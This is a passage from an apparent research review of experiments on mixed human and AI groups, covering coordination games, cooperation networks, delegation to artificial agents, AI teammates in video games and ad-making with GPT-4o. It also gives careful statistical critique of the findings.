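| Ben | 1/4 − 1/3 = −0.08 | Close to 0 | High |
| AI | 2/4 − 1/3 = +0.17 | High | Low |

The AI participates and responds most, but adds almost nothing. Ben adds something new, but it doesn't help with the task. Ana makes the only useful suggestion, yet her participation score is the same as Ben's. Her social impact is high only because the AI echoes her. An agent that answers everyone could raise the whole team's social impact scores without making any person more influential among the other people.

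Participation scores within a group always add up to zero, so an AI that writes more than its share pushes the people's average below zero even if they write as much as usual. Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, calculated these scores for 37 teams of two students and an AI, and for 37 teams of three students. The AI members averaged +0.07 and their human teammates −0.03, close to the −0.035 needed for the scores to add up to zero. Counting people's messages directly is a better way to find out whether they write less.

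The similarity scores also have limits. "Oxygen first" and "not oxygen first" are about the same subject, so the software may score a disagreement as a close match. Dowell and colleagues also developed and tested the method on chats among students. They expected productive members to have moderate internal cohesion, because people who score very high are probably repeating themselves. It is less certain that this interpretation suits a language-model agent, which can rephrase one point endlessly.

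### What members know about each other

Teams work better when members can anticipate each other. A shared mental model is the members' common understanding of the task and the team. Transactive memory is the shared knowledge of who knows what, so a group that has good transactive memory sends a medical question straight to its nurse.

Researchers can measure a shared mental model by asking each member how closely pairs of ideas, such as "altitude" and "photo quality", are related, then comparing the answers. They often measure transactive memory with a questionnaire about whether members have different specialities, trust each other's knowledge and work together smoothly.

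Researchers disagree about whether questionnaires designed for people still work when one group member is an AI. One argument for keeping them is that people act on their perceptions whether their teammates are humans or AIs. Using the same questions in all-human and mixed groups also lets researchers compare the two.

Survey questions can change their meaning in a mixed group. Someone who agrees that "my teammates are knowledgeable" may be thinking of the people, the AI or some average of them. In the public goods game of Mutzner and colleagues, participants with a supposed AI in their group described it as part of the team, but also as more of a tool than a teammate. Asking only whether it was part of the team, or only whether it was a tool or a teammate, would have given a misleading answer. Choi and colleagues object more broadly that surveys capture what people think of a collaboration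 but miss much of what happens in it. The same difficulties affect questionnaires about trust and responsibility.

It is also unclear who should fill in the questionnaire. A language-model agent will answer fluently, but its answers may have little to do with how it behaved during the task. Leaving the agent out means the "team" score describes only the people. An AI that stores a perfect list of everyone's expertise also does not give the group a transactive memory if nobody consults it.

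Tests of behaviour avoid some of these problems. Researchers could ask people to predict which questions the AI will answer correctly, then give the AI all the questions. Or they could give each group member a different piece of information and record whether the others ask the right member for it.

### Contributions and conditional cooperation

In a public goods game, the basic measure of cooperation is the contribution rate, the share of their money that people pay into the pot. In games with only two options, it is the share of choices that are cooperative. Contributions tend to fall as the game goes on, which an average over the whole game doesn't show. In Mutzner and colleagues' experiment, contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and ended at 30 to 40.

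Many people are conditional cooperators, who give more when others have given more. Researchers measure this with a regression:

contribution = *a* + *b* × others' last contribution + *c* × own last contribution + *d* × round number

*b* measures how strongly people respond to the rest of the group. Mutzner and colleagues estimated it at 0.14, so when the others had contributed 10 tokens more in the previous round, a person contributed about 1.4 tokens more. Habit, measured by *c*, had a stronger effect, at 0.28. Contributions also fell by about 0.6 tokens per round.

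The regression can also test whether people respond less to a group that includes an AI. The estimated difference in *b* between the two labels was 0.02, but the 95 per cent interval, from −0.14 to 0.11, was wider than the response itself. The data are compatible with people under the human label either ignoring the others or responding almost twice as strongly as people under the AI label. This is weak support for the researchers' view that conditional cooperation works the same way under both labels.

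The regression is also a poor guide to the effect of the bot's strategy. A bot that contributes everything presumably influences each person mainly by raising the other group members' contributions, which the regression holds constant, so the strategy's estimated effect will look small.

Even *b* may not be a causal effect, because group members influence one another and share a history. The artificial players in Suri and Watts's experiments help with this problem because they let the researchers set some of the group's contributions and observe the response.

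A choice alone also does not show why someone made it, since people may refuse to cooperate because they expect to be cheated or because they want to exploit a generous partner. After the group game, Mutzner and colleagues had people play a single prisoner's dilemma and predict their partner's choice. About a quarter expected defection and defected themselves, while a smaller share defected despite expecting cooperation.

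### Asking people about the norm

Contributions show what people do, but a norm also includes what they think others approve of. If researchers ask about this directly, people may give their private opinion or try to look good. To avoid this, the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber asked participants to rate how socially appropriate each action is, and paid them if their rating matched the most common one. The payment gives participants a reason to report what they think most people believe.

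Mutzner and colleagues adapted the method and had people rate five contributions. The average rating was 1.3 for contributing nothing, 2.38 for 25 tokens, 3.21 for 50, and about 3.45 for both 75 and 100. Participants apparently saw half as close to enough, which helps in judging a group that contributes 40. The researchers also asked participants what they thought the others had contributed and what they thought others expected. The median answers were 40.8 and 45.6 tokens, and the actual median contribution was 41.0.

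The ratings were almost the same whether the fourth player was labelled human or AI. However, the questions were about contributions in general, so they could not show whether people think an AI should contribute more than a person, or whether cheating an AI is more acceptable than cheating a person.

### Testing for equality

A result of "no significant difference" does not rule out a large effect. If groups with an AI label contributed 10 fewer tokens, with a standard error of 8, the 95 per cent interval would run from about −26 to +6, which includes a reduction of 25 tokens.

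An equivalence test presumes that an effect is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. It uses two one-sided tests, one for each end of the range of effects that the researchers consider too small to matter. Mutzner and colleagues set that range at −5 to 5 tokens, and their estimate was −0.40, with a standard error of 2.03.

1. The first test starts from the assumption that the AI label lowers contributions by at least 5 tokens. The estimate is (−0.40 + 5) ÷ 2.03 = 2.27 standard errors above that value, and *p* = 0.012.
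2. The second starts from the assumption that the label raises contributions by at least 5. The estimate is (−0.40 − 5) ÷ 2.03 = −2.66 standard errors away, and *p* = 0.004.

The researchers rejected both assumptions at the 5 per cent level, so they concluded that the difference lies between −5 and +5. Checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval fits inside these limits gives the same answer, because each test is one-sided with a 5 per cent error rate.

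The conclusion depends on the limit, so researchers should choose it before they see the results. The interval reached −3.75, so the same data would have failed the test with a limit of 3 tokens.

The conclusion that the label's effect was below 5 tokens also depends on the model behind the estimate, which appears to be the regression described above. That regression holds people's previous contributions constant, so its estimate leaves out any effect the label had by lowering those contributions. With a carry-over of 0.28 from one round to the next, a steady loss of 3.75 tokens a round builds up to 3.75 ÷ (1 − 0.28), or about 5.2 tokens. The label's effect was probably small, but the test is weaker evidence than it appears that the effect was below 5 tokens.

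### What a good score can hide

If four players start with 100 tokens each, an average contribution of 50 can mean that everyone gave half, or that two players gave everything and two gave nothing. The second group is less fair and probably less stable, so the spread of contributions matters as well as the average.

Accuracy has a similar weakness. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues note that a rare error in radiology or bail decisions can be extremely harmful. A team that is right slightly less often than the AI may still be preferable if the people in it catch the worst mistakes. In their 2026 analysis, they add that these performance scores do not show how learning or people's skills change over a longer period.

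Bots that help a group finish faster can leave its members less satisfied. In the colour game, some bots picked a colour at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. Afterwards, players rated their satisfaction with their neighbours' actions on a five-point scale. The more randomly the bots behaved, the less satisfied their neighbours were, even after Shirado and Christakis controlled for whether the group had won. Groups solved the most games with bots that held central positions and were random 10 per cent of the time, but players preferred bots that were never random. This does no harm in a five-minute game among strangers, but in a team that works together for months, annoyed members might start ignoring the bot or ask for its removal.

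## Can adding artificial agents help a group of people coordinate and cooperate?

Adding artificial agents sometimes helps, and the agents can be very simple. In the colour game, groups with three slightly random bots typically finished in less than half the time of all-human groups. But eight other kinds of bot in the same experiment brought no clear benefit, and later experiments with other games have had equally mixed results.

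### How a group gets stuck

A group can get stuck even when every player chooses sensibly. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) describes the smallest network in which this can happen with two colours. It has six players, A to F. C and D are linked to each other, C is also linked to A and B, and D is also linked to E and F. There are no other links.

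Suppose C and D are both green and the other four are orange. C and D clash, but if C changed to orange it would clash with both A and B, which is worse. D has the same problem. The four outer players have no clash and no reason to move. One random choice can free the group:

| Step | A | B | C | D | E | F | Clashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | orange | orange | green | green | orange | orange | 1 |
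| C picks orange at random | orange | orange | orange | green | orange | orange | 2 |
| A moves away from C's colour | green | orange | orange | green | orange | orange | 1 |
| B moves away from C's colour | green | green | orange | green | orange | orange | 0 |

C's move makes things worse at first, and it helps only if A or B reacts before C changes back. Too much randomness also does harm, because players keep undoing solutions the group has already found.

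### One kind of bot out of nine

Shirado and Christakis tested how much randomness helps and where in the network it should come from. For each session, their software built a new network by adding players one at a time and linking each newcomer to two existing players. This gave a few players many neighbours and most players two or three.

The three bots picked a colour at random 0, 10 or 30 per cent of the time. Otherwise they chose the colour least common among their neighbours. At 10 per cent, a bot makes about four random picks a minute, and one in three of these leaves its colour unchanged.

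The researchers tested each level of randomness with the three bots in the places with the most neighbours, the places with the fewest, or places chosen by chance. They used the survival curves described earlier to compare groups containing each of these nine kinds of bot with the all-human groups. For the bots with the most neighbours, the p-value was 0.827 with no randomness, 0.015 with 10 per cent and 0.350 with 30 per cent. For the six kinds of bot in the other two positions, the p-values ranged from 0.257 to 0.579.

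Only the central bots with 10 per cent randomness made a clear difference. The median time to finish fell from 232.4 to 103.1 seconds, and 85 per cent of groups with these bots finished within five minutes, compared with 67 per cent of all-human groups. The benefit was largest in networks with few solutions.

In 20 further sessions, the researchers fixed three central players at colours taken from a known solution. This requires knowing the whole network, while a bot sees only its neighbours. The two methods did not differ significantly in speed (p = 0.675), although with 20 sessions each, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

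The bots also changed how people played. When central bots were never random, people less often chose a colour that increased clashes, and clashes that nobody could fix alone lasted longer. When bots were random 30 per cent of the time, even people at the edge of the network became more erratic. Bots that were random 10 per cent of the time made people near the centre more random and people at the edge less random. Clashes that nobody could fix alone then became shorter, even between people who had no link to a bot.

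### How strong is the evidence?

One significant result among nine comparisons is weaker evidence than the same result from a single comparison. If no bot had any effect and the nine comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.015 or lower would be about 13 per cent. The difference in finished games is also small in absolute terms. Groups with these bots finished 17 of 20 games, and would have finished about 13 at the all-human rate.

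Other evidence makes pure luck a less likely explanation. Before looking at the nine comparisons, the researchers tested the hypothesis that all the curves were the same and rejected it (p = 0.024). Theory also predicts that a little randomness works better than none or a lot. The all-human groups showed a similar pattern, solving the most games when their best-connected members made a moderate number of "wrong" choices.

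The sessions with visible bots also repeated the successful condition with 340 new people, whose times were similar to the original ones (p = 0.435 for the difference). This supports the main result, but the repeat used matched networks, so if the first 20 networks happened to be easy, the repeat had the same advantage. The researchers did adjust for the number of solutions when comparing the bots with each other, and the benefit of central, slightly random bots remained.

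The effect is probably real, but the estimated 55.6 per cent cut in median time is likely to be too high, because the best result from several small conditions is usually due partly to luck.

### Who should be random?

Jones and colleagues used simulations without people to work out when random choices help. In the bow tie, if all six players follow the simple rule, the group gets stuck with probability 29/120, or about 24 per cent. Now suppose each player has a probability *r* of being one who sometimes chooses at random. If such players can do this at any time, any one of the six can eventually free the group, so it stays stuck only if none of them is random:

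P(stuck) = 29/120 × (1 − *r*)⁶

If random players deviate only when they have a clash, the outer four never do, and only C or D can free the group:

P(stuck) = 29/120 × (1 − *r*)²

With three bots among 20 players (*r* = 0.15), the probability of getting stuck is about 9 per cent if the random players can deviate at any time, and 17 per cent if they can do so only when they have a clash. This may explain why so few bots were enough in the 2017 experiment, since the bots made random choices whether or not they had a clash.

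In large simulated networks with many random players, it worked best for these players to move randomly only when they had a clash and none of their neighbours had just moved. When players had about 20 neighbours each, random moves at any time did more harm than good, because each wrong colour caused many clashes at once.

The simulations used two colours, and the bow-tie calculation does not apply to three, where the networks that get stuck are larger and more complicated. The simulations support the general explanation for the 2017 result, but they cannot show that 10 per cent is the right amount to use in an experiment.

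### Letting people leave

Randomness helps when players share a goal but cannot reach it, though it does little when members of a group gain by not cooperating. To address that second problem, Shirado and Christakis tried bots that changed who was connected to whom.

In their 2020 experiment, groups of 16 people played 30 rounds. Each person started with about four human neighbours and, in the sessions with bots, one bot. In each round, people either cooperated with all their neighbours or with none. Cooperating meant paying five cents per neighbour to give each of them ten cents. After every round, the software chose 5 per cent of the pairs of people at random and let one member of each pair cut an existing tie or make a new one.

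The control bots had no special power over ties. They either always cooperated or played tit-for-tat, copying their neighbour's last move. Neither kind stopped the usual decline in cooperation, and the payoffs suggest why. People had 5.4 neighbours on average, so cooperating cost a person about 27 cents, and the tit-for-tat bot returned only ten cents of that in the next round.

In a pair with the same payoffs, cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner would cost five cents and earn ten in return, so tit-for-tat has much more influence. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, found that people cooperated more with their next human partner after playing with tit-for-tat bots and less after playing with uncooperative ones. But their experiments used pairs, and the network experiment shows that such an effect may be too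 weak to change a group.

The other bots always cooperated and also offered their human neighbour an extra chance to change a tie. The person was free to decline. Some bots offered changes at random, some offered a new tie to a person who had just cooperated, and some offered to cut a tie to a person who had just defected (refused to cooperate). These are the average shares of people who cooperated:

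| Sessions | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Bots offer random changes | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Bots offer new ties to cooperators | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Bots offer to cut ties to defectors | 60.4% | 79.4% |

A cooperator with five neighbours, three of whom cooperate, receives 30 cents and pays 25, so she gains five cents a round. If she cuts her tie to one of the two defectors, she gains ten cents a round instead, and the defector earns ten cents less. Cutting ties to defectors therefore rewards cooperation and penalises defection. Cooperators ended up earning more than defectors only in these sessions.

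Introductions have the opposite effect. A defector who gains a tie to the cooperator receives ten more cents without giving anything in return, while the cooperator's own gain falls from five cents to zero. One person could also create a tie without the other's consent, so introductions might work better in a game where both have to agree.

The comparison with people-only groups exaggerates the effect of cutting ties to defectors. All three kinds of bot raised the share of pairs who could change their tie from 5 to 16 per cent per round, and random changes alone were enough to keep cooperation at about 68 per cent. Offering people the chance to cut ties to defectors added roughly 11 points. Groups in this condition also happened to start with the lowest cooperation rates, so part of their rise may be a return to the average, although they still finished well above the average starting rate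 of 68.2 per cent.

Although there were few groups, the tie-cutting bots did better than every alternative in the researchers' analysis of individual choices (p < 0.001). The effect also held in sessions where people knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from bots.

In a second experiment, a single bot with five ties joined each of eight groups. It cut ties with neighbours who defected and formed ties with cooperators. If a cooperating neighbour had ties to defectors, the bot offered that neighbour a chance to cut one of them. Otherwise, it offered to introduce the neighbour to another cooperator. Cooperation rose compared with the people-only groups (p < 0.001). More than half of the bot's later actions were introductions, which had failed when bots used them from the start. Introductions apparently became useful once people had dropped the defectors around them.

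Unlike the human players, these bots could give players extra chances to change ties. The experiment therefore shows the effect of using that power well. It is weaker evidence that an ordinary member could achieve the same by setting a good example, and the results for bots that only cooperated suggest that one could not.

### Passing ideas around

Groups searching for ideas have to coordinate in a looser sense. Members need to use what others have found, but if they all copy the best idea so far, they may miss a better one. *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups* (Ueshima, Jones and Christakis, 2024) studied this with 1,875 people in 125 groups of 15. The players tried to find a secret noun, such as "fratricide", among 20,000 possibilities. After each guess, they saw their neighbours' latest guesses and scores along with their own score, which was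 higher for words closer in meaning to the target.

In some games, two bots joined the network and carried guesses from one part of it to another, without proposing words of their own. If a bot's neighbours guessed "cat", "dog", "rat" and "desk", one kind of bot would pass on "cat", the word most similar to the rest. Another kind would pass on "desk", the least similar, and a third would choose one of the guesses at random.

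Groups made better guesses on average than people working alone, but adding bots had no clear overall effect. The researchers made some games harder by raising the scores of words around a decoy. Bots that passed along the most similar word did relatively better when there was no decoy, or when the decoy affected fewer words, than when 12,000 words had misleading scores. These bots probably helped by filtering out odd guesses, which is useful only if typical guesses are already getting closer to the right answer.

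This success is limited, because a bot can do better in easy games than in hard ones without improving on having no bot. Even in the games without a decoy, results with each type of bot were not statistically distinguishable from results without bots. The bots also had no significant effect on the best guess in a game, which matters most if a group needs only one good idea. They also added ties to the network, which in itself put more information in circulation.

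Language-model agents can also contribute words of their own. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), people and Gemini 2.5 agents played a similar game in which everyone saw the best guess so far. Mixed groups did better than both all-human and all-AI groups. People made more unique guesses when playing with AI, and the agents used a wider vocabulary when playing with people. The researchers attribute part of the advantage to mixing different kinds of player. This would fit the weak results for bots that only relayed what people had already said.

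### Sending an agent instead

An artificial agent can also play in a person's place. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a game where a group must prevent a loss. Six players start with 40 units each and pay in 0, 2 or 4 units per round for ten rounds. If the total reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90 per cent chance that everyone loses everything. If all six pay 2 units every round, they reach the target and keep 20 each.

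| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Six people | 8 of 12 (66.7%) |
| Six agents that people chose from a list | 13 of 15 (86.7%) |
| Six agents that people programmed | 7 of 8 (87.5%) |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 (68.8%) |

Delegation may work as a commitment, because people have to settle on a plan before the game starts and can't withdraw in anger when somebody else pays nothing. But only the last row describes mixed groups, and these did no better than all-human groups, even though the researchers had taken the agents from successful groups. In the mixed groups that failed, 12 of the 15 people thought the humans had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed very slightly more.

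The delegation result is also based on few groups. Of the 15 groups with chosen agents, 13 reached the target, and ten would have done so at the success rate of the all-human groups. In addition, the all-human groups came from an earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned between those groups and the others.

A larger study, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), found a less favourable result. In it, 115 groups of four played for a target of 80 units, with a 50 per cent risk of losing everything if they missed it. When players could contribute any whole number of units from 0 to 4 per round, 91 per cent of the groups playing for themselves succeeded, compared with about half of the groups that delegated to artificial agents. When they could contribute only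 0, 2 or 4, there was no significant difference.

The agents contributed more often than people did, but their groups' totals varied much more. If the target is 80 and one group pays 70 while another pays 90, the average meets the target but the first group still fails. People playing for themselves could see the total and adjust in the final rounds, while people who delegated had to rely on the instructions they had written in advance.

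Commitment did have one advantage, which appeared in an unexpected second game that every group played. People could reprogram their agents before this game, and those whose agents had failed in the first raised their contributions considerably. Among groups playing for themselves, those that had failed tended to contribute less in the second game than those that had succeeded.

The two studies differ in group size, risk and available choices, so it is unclear why their results differ. The lower risk certainly changes the incentive to pay. When the risk is 90 per cent, members of a group that pays nothing keep 4 units each on average, far less than the 20 they could secure by paying their share. When the risk is 50 per cent, either choice leaves them with 20 units on average, and a group may reasonably decide to gamble.

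### When the agents all think alike

In the road game, as in the colour game, players need to make different choices, but here the agents reduced the variety in the group. If *n* of the 20 players take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80*n*/20 minutes, or 60 minutes with an even split. Each day, players received a tip naming the road that had previously been emptier and a warning that others might follow the tip.

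All-human groups stayed close to an even split, with an average trip of about 62 minutes, which is what they would have achieved by tossing coins. Some people regularly followed the tip and others regularly avoided it, and these habits roughly cancelled out. Nearly all the GPT agents avoided the tip, which is why groups made up only of agents had slow trips (about 96 minutes with 20 agents).

Ezaki and colleagues measured imbalance as the distance from an even split, from 0 to 0.5 when everyone is on the same road. The all-human groups in the first row come from a separate, slightly earlier study:

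| Agents among 20 players | Imbalance | Average trip, everyone | Average trip, people | Average trip, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 61.8 min | 61.8 min | – |
| 5 | 0.07 | 61.3 min | 61.3 min | 61.2 min |
| 10 | 0.09 | 61.9 min | 57.2 min | 66.5 min |
| 15 | 0.26 | 71.0 min | 43.5 min | 80.2 min |

With five or ten agents, people kept the traffic balanced by taking the road the agents avoided. They followed the tip 65 per cent of the time with five agents, 83 per cent with ten and 91 per cent with 15. With ten or 15 agents, this share rose during the session, so people seem to have learned from their travel times.

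With 15 agents, the five people could no longer offset the agents' choice of road. If all the agents take one road and all the people take the other, the agents' trips last 80 minutes, the people's last 40, and the imbalance is 0.25. The observed figures were very close to these. Each person benefited, but the group as a whole lost an average of about ten minutes per trip.

The order in which people arrived limits what the experiment can show about cause and effect. Groups with five agents needed 15 people, and the researchers filled these larger quotas first. Early arrivals were therefore more likely to be placed in groups with few agents, and they may differ from latecomers in experience or attentiveness, for example. The researchers also authorised some of the later sessions after seeing early results.

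This matters most for the claim that people change their behaviour as the share of agents grows, and less for the jump in imbalance with 15 agents. In 80 per cent of the rounds analysed, all 15 agents chose the same road, so no five people could have brought the imbalance below 0.25.

### Position, rule and share

An agent's position in the network can matter as much as its generosity. *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks* examines bots that never share anything, starting from the prediction that such a bot will push people to share with each other if it is in the central position, but hinder them if it is slightly further out. Results with very random bots in the colour game suggest that a bad rule also does more damage when the bot following it is central.

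An agent's rule has to suit the group's problem, so experimenters need to know why all-human groups fail before choosing what the agent should do. An agent that chooses randomly can help a group that is stuck, but all-human groups in the road game were already balanced and had little to gain from any agent. An agent that passes on the typical guess helps only if most people are roughly right.

The clearest successes used few agents. Three bots among 20 players helped in the colour game, and one bot with 16 people raised cooperation. When agents make up a larger share of the group, how they depend on each other becomes important. The review *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) argues that tight clusters of similar AI agents can agree faster but also lose diversity faster, which is harmful when a problem requires exploration.

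Agents that imitate people do not always help a group coordinate either. In *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game*, Takko, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021) had 30 players in three colours swap places on a network until each colour formed one connected cluster. All four all-human games reached the maximum score. The mixed games, with 15 people and 15 agents modelled on earlier human players, did not reach it within the 15 rounds allowed. The study included only 13 games, and the same volunteers played the all-human games first, so tiredness could have contributed to the lower scores in the mixed games.

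No experiment here varied the agents' position, the rule they followed and their share of the group together. The colour game always had three bots, and the agents in the road game's mixed groups all used the same GPT model with the same instructions. It is therefore unknown whether six slightly random bots would have helped more than three, or whether 15 road agents with different habits would have avoided the traffic jam.

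## What happens when an AI takes a teammate's place?

A team can perform worse when an AI replaces one of its members, even if the AI plays better than the person who left. Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) found this in a laboratory experiment with a video game, reported in *Super Mario Meets AI*. Teams with AI have done better in experiments with advertisements, product ideas and word puzzles, but in those tasks nobody has to match a partner's movements from second to second.

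### A better player and a worse team

Kogut described the experiment in a *Harvard Business Review* interview, *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (2024). Participants played Dash and Dine, a game from *Super Mario Party* that gives players one minute to collect ingredients for a recipe. Each participant first played four rounds alone so the researchers could measure their skill. Two teams of two then shared a screen and had to collect ingredients without running into each other. After six rounds, the researchers replaced one person in some of the 110 teams with the game's built-in computer player, and the teams played six more rounds.

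In solo play, the computer player collected 7.5 ingredients per round and people collected 6.4. Only 3 per cent of people did better than the computer. But in the first round after the change, teams with a computer player collected 8 per cent fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both people. The gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last one.

If a team collects about twice as much as one person playing alone, or roughly 13 ingredients per round, the loss was about one ingredient in the first round and half an ingredient in each of the next four. That matches the total loss of three that Kogut reports. The teams had not fully recovered when the gap closed. They had swapped an average player for one who collects 1.1 more ingredients, so they should have been about 9 per cent ahead by then.

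One explanation is that people lost track of where their teammates were going. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* reports that people with a computer player on their team became worse at anticipating each other's movements and bumped into teammates more often. After six rounds together, two people have probably worked out who goes left and who goes right, but a replacement joins without that knowledge.

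Because a new human teammate would not know it either, the researchers also placed new human players in some teams, as an earlier abstract of *Super Mario Meets AI* explains. Kogut says in the interview that a new computer player also disrupted the neighbouring team, which still had both its human players, but a new human player did not. The neighbouring team's losses contributed as much to the overall decline as those of the team the computer player joined. All four players shared the same space, so a computer player that moved in unfamiliar ways presumably got in everyone's way.

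People also trusted their team less and put in less effort. In the surveys, 84 per cent preferred human teammates, although the whole team earned a bonus for good results. Broken habits explain the timing better than dislike of the AI does, because people can build new habits in a few minutes. Participants' results improved as they played with the AI, even though they were more suspicious of it afterwards than before.

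The participants knew which player was artificial, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of how the computer played. Performance fell most in low- and medium-skilled teams, while highly skilled teams collected slightly more ingredients with the computer player than without it. Kogut advises managers to pair AI only with their most skilled workers, but a one-minute game is weak evidence for such broad advice.

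### The same AI at two speeds

If timing is the problem, slowing the AI down should help. In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task* (2026), Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez tested this with pairs rather than larger groups. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it. The AI had learned the game by playing with copies of itself for five million steps, using proximal policy optimisation, a standard trial-and-error method.

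In one study, the AI made a decision on every frame of the game. In the other, the same AI waited between actions for intervals taken from the timing of human players. The researchers compared the mixed pairs with pairs of people and pairs of AIs, using this ratio:

complementarity = soups delivered by mixed pairs ÷ soups delivered by the better of human pairs and AI pairs

A value above 1 means that mixed pairs did best. The result was 0.13 with the fast AI and 0.75 with the slowed one.

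This looks like a huge improvement, but slowing the AI also slowed the AI pairs, which the ratio uses as its standard. These invented numbers produce the same ratios:

| | Human pairs | AI pairs | Mixed pairs | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI | 4 soups | 20 soups | 2.6 soups | 0.13 |
| Slowed AI | 4 soups | 4 soups | 3 soups | 0.75 |

Here the mixed pairs barely improve, and nearly all of the change comes from the AI pairs getting worse. In the actual experiment, the AI pairs also lost their advantage and fell level with human pairs (p = 0.99). The ratio of 0.75 is still useful because it means that mixed pairs delivered about a quarter fewer soups than two people or two slowed AIs, and both differences were significant (p = 0.04 and p = 0.03).

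The human pairs that the human-AI teams were compared with may have been unusually good. After excluding people who had missing data or did not do the cooking tasks, Roessling and colleagues kept 62 of 113 human pairs, compared with 91 of 101 people who played with the fast AI and 85 of 109 who played with the slowed one. Losing one person removes a whole human pair, so some of this difference is unavoidable. But pairs who worked badly together may also have been more likely to drop out.

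Slowing the AI did change how pairs divided the work. People did more than their share of every task when the AI was fast. After it was slowed, it concentrated on onions while people did more of the plating, and the workload was more balanced. So a clearer division of labour was not enough to make mixed pairs perform as well as human pairs.

The AI had trained only with partners that acted as fast as it did, so a person who takes half a second to move would have been unlike any partner it had trained with. The researchers therefore suggest training an AI with partners of many speeds, which might work better than slowing it down.

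### The synthetic pilot

Crew members also had trouble anticipating each other's needs in the older drone experiments, where they had minutes rather than fractions of a second to act. The artificial pilot was a program built on ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking. Crews with an artificial member matched crews of human novices, but their members offered each other less information unprompted. To offer information at the right time, a crew member has to know what a colleague will need next, much as a player in Dash and Dine has to know where a teammate is heading.

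A later review, *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025), summarises studies of teams with at least two people and an AI. These teams tend to communicate and coordinate less effectively than all-human teams, but the results for team performance conflict. Many of the studies used imagined situations or had a hidden person play the AI.

### Making advertisements with an agent

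In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral paired each of 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent and gave each pair 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and could generate pictures with DALL-E 3. Like the human participants, it could write messages, edit the text and choose images. The software prompted it every ten seconds to act or wait. Only people could submit a finished advertisement.

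The participants submitted 11,024 advertisements. People with an AI partner each submitted 50 per cent more than people with a human partner. But a human pair has two workers, so a person with an AI submitted only about three quarters as many as a human pair. Both partners in a human pair had to confirm their submissions. A person with an AI presumably did not have to wait for this, so part of the gain per person may come from the rules of the software.

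The experiment had no condition in which people worked alone. They might have made as many advertisements alone as with the agent, in which case the gain would come from not having to work with another person. Ju and Aral point to earlier studies in which AI tools made individuals more productive, but they acknowledge that they can't tell from their own data how much the agent added.

Other people then rated the advertisements on seven-point scales. Advertisements by mixed pairs scored 0.33 points higher for text and 0.13 points lower for images than those by human pairs, and raters were equally likely to say they would click on either kind. Texts from mixed pairs were also more alike, as they were closer in meaning to the average text in their condition.

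The weaker images may reflect the limits of 2024 models more than a general weakness of AI partners. Ju and Aral expect AI to get better at choosing and designing images. The uniformity could last longer, because it probably comes from having the same model write part of every advertisement.

Ju and Aral tested the advertisements on real readers by running almost 2,000 of them on the social network X in early 2025. The advertisements appeared 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks, a rate of about 0.15 per cent. The type of team made no significant difference to the click rate, the cost per click or the time people spent on the report. Better text was associated with slightly more clicks and better images with a slightly lower cost per click, so the researchers argue that the strengths of the two kinds of team offset each other.

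These strengths made very little difference to clicks, however. Each extra point for text quality was associated with a click-through rate 0.007 percentage points higher, so the mixed pairs' lead of 0.33 points would add about 0.002 percentage points to a rate of 0.15 per cent. The two kinds of advertisement probably performed alike because the differences in rated quality were too small to matter much to readers.

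### What the random assignment covers

Ju and Aral assigned partners at random, so they can attribute the differences in output and quality to the partner. But they weakened this comparison by excluding 83 sessions in which a human partner quit or ran out of time. This could not happen with an AI partner, so the exclusions affected only the condition with human partners. The remaining participants did not differ significantly between the conditions in age, gender, employment or personality.

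Having an AI partner also changed how people worked. People made 62 per cent fewer text edits when their partner was an AI. They left 58 per cent of the text work to the AI, compared with 50 per cent to a human partner, a relative increase of 17 per cent. The figure for human pairs is 50 per cent by definition, because whatever one partner doesn't write, the other does. In mixed pairs, the researchers counted any sudden change of more than ten characters as the AI's work, so text that a person pasted in could be counted as the AI's.

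However, the experiment didn't assign people to delegate more or less. Among people with an AI partner, those who delegated more had better-rated texts, but they may have differed in other ways, such as their experience with AI. Full delegation was associated with text ratings 0.30 points higher than no delegation. Even if delegation caused that whole difference, an extra 8 percentage points of delegation would account for only about 0.02 of the 0.33 points by which mixed pairs led. People who delegated more also submitted fewer advertisements, so delegation can't explain the higher output either. A simpler explanation for the better text is that GPT-4o wrote well and would have done so even for people who delegated only half the work.

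The result for recognising the AI is also a correlation. Participants learned what their partner was only at the end. Before that, they rated how strongly they agreed that it was an AI. The researchers counted 94.5 per cent of those with an AI partner as correct, but only 57.6 per cent of those with a human partner. They treated a rating in the middle of the scale as a belief that the partner was an AI, so undecided participants raised the first figure and lowered the second.

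People who recognised the AI delegated more and wrote a larger share of messages about the task. This could be because they adapted to it, but people comfortable with AI may also be quicker to spot it and readier to hand over work. To test whether recognition changes behaviour, researchers would have to tell a random half of the participants what their partner is.

### A tool at Procter & Gamble

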